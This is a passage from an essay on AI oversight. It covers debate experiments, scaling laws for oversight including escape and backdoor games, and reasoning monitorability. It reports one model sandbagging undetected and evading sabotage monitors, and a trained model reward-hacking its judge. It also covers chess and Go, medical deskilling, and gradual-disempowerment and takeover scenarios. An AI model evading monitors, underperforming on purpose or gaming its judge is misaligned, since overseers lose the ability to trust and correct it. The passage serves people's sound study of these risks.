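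| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. An articulate machine can easily talk people out of a true belief when nobody contradicts it. Rahman and colleagues found that about half of the judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one when the adviser argued for it.

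The improvement in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below 50 per cent accuracy and would have gained almost nine points by tossing a coin. They finished at 57.6 per cent, which would be a poor basis for approving anything dangerous. Combining several judges' votes, with confident votes counting for more, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right in 74 per cent of cases. People could therefore act on the confident verdicts and treat the others as unresolved, provided those questions can be left open.

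Replacing human judges with cheaper AI models may not work as well. Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges, without giving them any beliefs beforehand. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The accuracy of most of the other models changed little. Groups of identical AI judges that discussed a debate tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right.

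Debate may be more useful for training than these single judgments suggest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its marks went up while its answers got worse. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers, but accuracy stayed high for longer as training continued. This is important when nobody has the correct answers, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

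Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. This counts against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with judges like this one. The researchers think critics will probably exploit such biases by default. The word limit prevented this, but it can also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw properly.

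### How success falls as the gap widens

All these experiments use machines that are not very far ahead of their judges, if they are ahead at all. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They measured it in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven games. Language models of different strengths then played four games in which a guard tried to stop an opponent:

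- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** A judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- **Backdoor Code.** A reviewer looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

The researchers also considered overseeing in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. Smaller gaps are easier to manage, but every stage has to succeed, and five stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. With the best number of stages and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. Debate's result is hardly better than the others,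 because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. The chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. If that held at higher levels of capability, people could gain a good deal by improving the judges. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from being smarter, though mostly because their programs worked more often rather than because they hid the malicious part better.

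A small risk of failure also adds up if people have to take it repeatedly. If the chance of permanently losing control is *p* each time, and people take the risk once every period *τ*, the time until they have an even chance of having lost it is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

With a 1 per cent risk every month, this comes to about five years and nine months. The formula is sound, but nobody has a good value for *p*. The models in these games were playing a part assigned by a prompt, and Engels and colleagues admit that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The results support the claim that a wider gap makes oversight harder more strongly than they support any estimate of how likely oversight is to fail in practice.

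### Looking inside the machine

A judge in a debate sees only the arguments the machines present. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what happens inside a model. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that appear when the model deals with a certain subject, then strengthen a pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes as they expect. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude started mentioning the bridge in almost every answer.

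These patterns can reveal more than the subject of a conversation. In *Trust Functions*, the weak teacher's internal states contained information about whether its labels were right. Carro and colleagues used internal patterns to push small open models towards true or false beliefs. This worked best when they also gave the models written instructions. If researchers could find the pattern that stands for "the diamond is gone", the vault's owner would not have to rely on the system's report.

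It is hard to know what a pattern stands for. Researchers usually decide by comparing it with examples that people have labelled, so, as with the vault's reporter, a pattern that seems to mean "true" might mean "a person would think this is true". Other patterns may not match any concept people already have, though Kim taught grandmasters a few of these.

### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. This is easier than interpreting the numbers inside a model because the text is in ordinary language, but the text may leave out things that affected the answer. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

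Written reasoning soon became less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its model GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

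OpenAI also reported some reassuring results. Astra evaded the monitors mostly when testers had told it to, and the company found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The drop is good news if the monitors would have noticed misbehavior. But if they relied partly on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop might only mean that the reasoning revealed less. The concern is practical, since AI agents acted outside their permitted scope in 2026 before their developers noticed.

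The design of future models could make their reasoning even harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", which send information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read the reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without such a standard, a company that kept its models' reasoning in plain words could have a slower or more expensive product than its competitors.

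## What do people still add where machines perform better?

Most methods of oversight include people because their judgment is supposed to improve the result. Chess has the longest record of how that contribution changes as machines get stronger. Players have combined their judgment with computers' since the 1990s, and every game has a score.

### When the chess player stopped helping

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, at what he called "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, because Topalov could now use one to avoid missing tactics.

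From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams in these events outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

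By then the human partner seldom added chess judgment of his own, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). He mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed. Human teammates can talk to find out who is better at what, but Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that this is impossible with a neural network that cannot explain itself.

Even in those years the teams' advantage was smaller than the tournament results suggest. In 2013 the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same period. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he reports that teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse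 than the computers. The second ranking was a little unfair to the teams, because the computers that made the smallest errors had played with longer time limits.

According to a February 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, chess engines had for years been too strong for pairing them with a human to make sense. Choosing between engines had become useful again because some now worked on quite different principles, but a program made the choice.

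The human contribution in chess most likely disappeared some time in the 2010s, but nobody can date the change exactly because the big freestyle tournaments stopped while people were still helping. Correspondence players may use engines and have days to think, but their top events now end almost entirely in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results what the players add. A player who accepts every move the engine suggests can't be weaker than the engine, and if he improves on it slightly, a faster computer would probably bring the same improvement. Licklider's "fairly long interim" lasted at least eleven years in chess, counting from Deep Blue's victory to the last of the freestyle tournaments.

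### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

People can also study a stronger machine and then play without it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how far each move fell short of the best one available.

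The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs came out the following year.

Players also became more original. In each game the researchers found the first move that led to a sequence nobody in their records had played before. This move tends to come later as the records grow, but after 2016 it came earlier. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality, but afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse.

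The players evidently did more than memorise the machine's moves. They learned something they could adapt to new cases, which is part of understanding it. About 40 per cent of their moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. So did their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, and their moves between the 21st and the 50th. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence with no precedent, so the players had no earlier game to remember. The study only compares the years before and after AlphaGo, so something else could in theory have caused the improvement, but it is hard to think what would have ended 66 flat years at just that moment.

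None of this let people catch up with the machine. Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he had to study Go more, but he retired in 2019, saying AI could not be defeated. The professionals' better moves still win games because their opponents are human and tournaments bar computers.

### Thirteen concepts from AlphaZero

Go players had to work out the ideas behind AlphaGo's moves for themselves, but the grandmasters in Been Kim's study of AlphaZero received a lesson. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes that lesson in detail.

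AlphaZero examines many possible lines of play from a position and chooses one. The researchers compared the numbers inside its network along the chosen line with those along a line it had rejected. They then searched for a pattern, using as few of those numbers as possible, that was stronger at every step of the chosen line. If the plan was to avoid something, they looked for a pattern that was weaker at every step.

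Many concepts found in this way were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each one from examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of them. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder, which were too well described by patterns from human games to count as new, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts.

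Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
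| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked a seemingly trivial pawn move, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, AlphaZero later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn move exposed the enemy king. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis, and went from zero to two out of four on this concept.

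Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes one of the failures, on a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played a more conventional one, which counted as wrong.

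The study had a very small sample of four people and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may partly have prompted players to look for stranger moves in general. A second group that studied equally strange positions with no common concept would have helped settle this.

Chess may also be unusually easy to teach in this way. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be identified in its network. The grandmasters therefore already had many concepts in common with AlphaZero before they learned from it. People might have far fewer in common with a machine that had developed its own theory of biology.

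### When the person makes the answer worse

Chess tournaments ban computers, but in workplaces a person more often sees the machine's advice and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

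| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

People did better with a machine's help than alone, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance.

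The most important distinction for the future is whether people or machines do better alone. One group of researchers ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the system alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the machine.

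When the only question is whether a review is fake, a person who overrules the machine is right exactly when the machine is wrong, so overruling it helps only if the person is right more than half the time in those cases. If the participants had overruled the machine on 20 reviews in every 100, for example, they must have been right about 8 and wrong about 12 to lose four percentage points of accuracy. Overruling well gets harder as the machine improves, which is Bainbridge's "impossible task" again. If the machine makes one mistake in 100 cases, someone who overrules it three times will make the final decisions less accurate than the machine's, even if she catches the mistake.

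Telling people how confident the machine was, or explaining its advice, made no significant difference on average. This casts some doubt on the assumption in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that tools for interpreting a system's output help overseers.

The results varied enormously between experiments, though, and the systems in them are old by the standards of 2026. The analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone, where a partnership might be most useful. In over 95 per cent of cases the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Only three experiments assigned each side a set part of the work in advance. Their gain was 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

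If the general pattern holds, people will stop being useful as checkers one task at a time, as machines overtake them. They may not notice, because they will still do better with the machine than they did without it.

### Do doctors lose their eye?

A person who works with a machine may also get worse at working alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the system was off on some days, the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from before and after its introduction.

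In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, although the difference between that and the original 28.4 could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing AI-assisted with unassisted examinations may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if working with it had already made doctors worse at unassisted ones.

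There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole drop, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against assuming so. Examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from the waiting list. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the change. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most, as expected if those rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

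The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten much of it in three months. The researchers suspect that people who get used to a machine's help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors lost some attention rather than skill, and attention should be easier to recover.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases. The figures for inexperienced doctors were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. AI helped them while they used it, but after adjustment for differences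 between patients, their detection rate once it was removed was no better than before they had used it.

The Norwegian trial was small too, and three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a modest decline, but hardly with one as large as in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but it looked at only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. It is therefore too early to say whether AI makes doctors worse.

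Go players may have learned more from their machines than endoscopists have. Professional players study with the program but then have to play without it. They also find out within hours whether they won, whereas an endoscopist who misses a polyp may never hear about it.

### Who does the research at AI companies?

AI companies have published some of the most striking figures on how much of a skilled job machines can take over, but these mostly cover their own staff and products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its products in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and one had not written any in five months.

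Anthropic reported these numbers itself, and lines of code are a poor measure of who contributed what. Claude also wrote nearly all of the Riemann code, and Alpöge expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary. An engineer who decides what a program should do and rejects two bad versions contributes a great deal without writing any code.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks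 the intern completed successfully had needed a person to step in.

There is less independent evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a public test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But someone else had already chosen the question and found the answer. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, described a harder test, which gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that people that summer still added an important skill, the ability to tell a good result from a bad one.

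Checking work takes time, and at Anthropic human code review has become the new bottleneck, as The Decoder reports. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose engineers spend 60 per cent of their time writing code and 40 per cent reviewing it. If a machine writes the code ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 2.2 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the job would go only 2.5 times faster. As the machine speeds up, human review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and a company could gain more by doing without the reviewers.

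Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The article says people remain involved mainly because of their "research taste", the judgment to decide which problems are worth solving.

### What accuracy leaves out

Research taste consists of predicting which experiments will produce useful results and deciding what the research is for. People may be better at predicting for now, as they once were at choosing between chess programs, but a company can compare a machine's predictions with the results and give it the job once it does better. A machine could also work out the cost and chance of success of studying malaria or baldness, but somebody still has to care more about one than the other.

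Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some work cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. The safety reasons are mostly about accuracy, since a person may catch a disastrous mistake, so they weaken as machines get better. The legal and ethical reasons often have little to do with accuracy.

People contribute to a colonoscopy in two ways. The endoscopist looks for polyps, and if a machine working alone found more of them, it would be hard to justify keeping the endoscopist to look for them. The patient decides whether to have the examination, and her decision counts even if she is no better than the machine at anything. If a machine could predict that decision correctly 99 times out of 100, a doctor who relied on the prediction and never asked her would still be examining her without her consent.

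Responsibility is a more doubtful reason for keeping people. A judge who sentences someone has to give reasons, and can be challenged on them. A defendant might sensibly prefer her to a machine that made slightly fewer mistakes but couldn't be held accountable. But she is responsible only if she could have decided differently. If a hospital keeps a doctor to sign one of a machine's reports every ten seconds, she will take the blame for errors she had no chance of catching, and her patients will be no safer.

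Keeping a person in charge can therefore be worth some loss of accuracy, depending on why the person is there. Nobody's consent was at stake in the hotel reviews, so having people decide only led to more mistakes. A patient who turns down an operation that would probably have helped her may lose much more, but most people still think the decision should be hers.

The two kinds of contribution also depend on each other. If doctors can no longer tell when a machine's advice looks wrong, the patient will still make the decision, but she will have nowhere to go for a second opinion.

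## Why might people give up control when no one takes it?

A hospital that buys a machine to read its scans wants better or cheaper readings. If every hospital buys one and young doctors stop learning to read scans, patients can no longer get a human second opinion, even though no hospital intended this. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions like this, without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that all of humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, without a sudden leap in AI or machines plotting against people.

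### Why institutions have needed people

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason may be that these systems have never been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without them.

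A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If machines did all the work more cheaply, companies would no longer need to pay her, and once she had little to spend, they would have less reason to sell her coffee.

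Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have much less reason to keep any of these people content. Rentier states, which live mostly on revenue from oil or similar resources, suggest what might follow. Their rulers need little tax from ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

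Ideas have also needed people to spread them. A sect that told its members to starve would soon die out, but machines could keep spreading its message. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example of a pattern that machines help spread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

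In the worst case, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live. In a milder case, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence on the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and reach more people than ever. In this milder case, people would be close to spectators, though the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

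### Would the systems correct one another?

If the economy stopped providing for people, the state could support them, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use the money to influence laws and opinions, as tobacco companies did for decades. Losing influence in one system would therefore make it harder for people to keep influence in the others.

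But these connections could also work in people's favour. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies risks from AI, saw no reason why three systems that start out serving people would not keep one another that way. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology to make a similar criticism, that such scenarios count only the feedback that strengthens a trend and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail, and people who expect machines to displace them may organise long before the machines can.

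Jedlička is a little unfair here, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They suggest several remedies, including requiring human oversight by law and taxing AI revenue to pay for human work. But they expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that holds back may fall behind others that don't. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how strong the competition is, which they don't estimate.

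### Two related warnings

Paul Christiano had described a similar decline with a different cause in *What failure looks like* (2019), and called it "going out with a whimper". He argued that trial and error makes machines good at whatever people can measure, which is often not quite what they want. A system that has to reduce reported crime, for instance, can discourage people from reporting it. People notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. Eventually the systems become so complicated that only machines can improve the measures, and human reasoning no longer has much effect on where society goes.

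Christiano also described a sudden loss of control, which he called "going out with a bang." Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. If they detected during a war or another crisis that people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, they might stop behaving well. In both of his scenarios, the machines pursue something other than what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each machine did what its owner asked.

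In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus mainly on people in power. They argue that when wealth comes from AI, governments and companies will have no more reason to invest in ordinary people than the rulers of some oil states have now. Most people would lose their influence, though a few might keep theirs.

Drago and Laine imagine a company in 2030 that can buy an AI system for $10,000 a year. It does every task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than the junior staff, at a fifth of the cost or less. The company stops hiring beginners, then lays off junior staff, then managers, and at each stage it finds that keeping people involved slows the system down and makes the results worse. In a few companies the board then replaces the executives, though Drago and Laine say this step is their most speculative. They think regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow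 the process, and they reject the idea that it is inevitable.

### Fifteen decisions a day or 480

Suppose a bank's machine takes one minute to decide on a loan, and a person takes thirty minutes to review the decision. If they finish each application before starting the next, they get through about 15 in an eight-hour day. Without review, the machine gets through 480. The bank could hire 30 people to review all 480, but it would have to pay their salaries, and every applicant would still wait an extra half hour.

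Review is worth it for the bank only if

$$e \times c \times L > R + D,$$

where *e* is the chance that the machine makes a mistake, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is what the mistake would cost, *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* is the cost of the delay.

Say a mistake costs the bank $2,000, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of mistakes, and each review costs $25 in wages and $10 in delay. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a review saves $60 on average and costs $35, so the bank keeps the reviews. If the machine's error rate falls to 1 per cent, a review saves only $12 on average, and the bank drops them. The bank breaks even on reviews at an error rate of just under 3 per cent.

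Other things are likely to change as the machine improves, and most of them also weaken the case for review. The mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of them, the bank drops review at an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. Once a rival bank answers in a minute, customers become less willing to wait, so delay costs more. A reviewer also costs the bank money by overruling some correct decisions, as people did in the experiment with fake hotel reviews.

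If the bank bore all the losses itself, it would be right to drop review at some point. But suppose each mistake costs the bank $2,000 and costs the applicant and other people another $18,000, for a total of $20,000. Review is then worth having until the error rate falls to about 0.3 per cent. The bank counts only its own loss, so it stops reviewing at about 3 per cent, ten times the error rate that would justify stopping.

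Legal liability is the obvious remedy. A bank that had to pay the full $20,000 would keep its reviewers as long as their benefit to everyone exceeded their cost. Liability works less well if victims cannot prove that the machine was at fault, or if the damage is larger than the company can pay. It also only delays the end of review, because a good enough machine would get below 0.3 per cent as well.

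However, the bank could still have people review some decisions. One person could check a random sample of about 3 per cent of each day's decisions, which would miss most individual mistakes but could reveal a pattern. Review also remains worthwhile for much longer when the stakes are high. If a mistake would cost a billion dollars, the same $35 review would pay for itself even if the machine were wrong only once in 17 million decisions. We should expect human review to disappear first from small, frequent decisions, and people could keep it for large ones if they recognised them in time.

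But many small decisions can add up to a large one. When a bank stops having people review loans, slightly fewer people know how to judge a loan, and there are slightly fewer places where anyone can say no. The bank itself loses almost nothing from this, so it has no reason to include the effect in *L*. If thousands of companies make the same calculation, delegation may become a handover of control, and a court would have trouble deciding whom to blame.

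### Do people already rely on machines too much?

The bank gives up review because it costs too much. People may also give up their judgment when they would lose nothing by keeping it, because of automation bias. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had volunteers do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that gave very reliable but imperfect advice. Those with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when it conflicted with other instruments that they knew were completely reliable.

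More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Claude rated the conversations on a four-step scale, and in a test more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's.

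Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and apparently sent what the chatbot wrote.

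Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people in the second group had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

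In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody knows why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the study's most worrying result, because a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

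These figures are weak evidence about whether humanity is losing control, because they cover one company's product and come from that company's own study. The study also deliberately leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues do not count deferring to a machine, or losing a skill to it, as harmful in itself, just as someone who uses GPS is not worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. That view is reasonable when one person loses a skill, but not when everyone does. The study does show that some people hand over very personal decisions when no competitor is forcing them to.

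Many experts expect this to become common. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked 386 of them about life with more advanced AI, and 56 per cent said AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. On a separate question, 45 per cent thought people would be only a little resilient to such change or not resilient at all. Many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively. These are opinions, not a forecast, and "influence, guide or control" could cover anything from recommending a film to deciding a prison sentence.

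### Would owners and voters keep their power?

People who lose their jobs keep their property and their votes. Davidson argues that if machines earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He accepts that wealth might end up with very few people, but that would concentrate power among humans.

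Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Someone who loses her savings can usually go back to work, but she couldn't in an economy without human jobs. He also doubted that income in someone's name gives that person any say over it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king doesn't decide how to spend tax revenue, as medieval kings did. Christiano likewise imagined investors who own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

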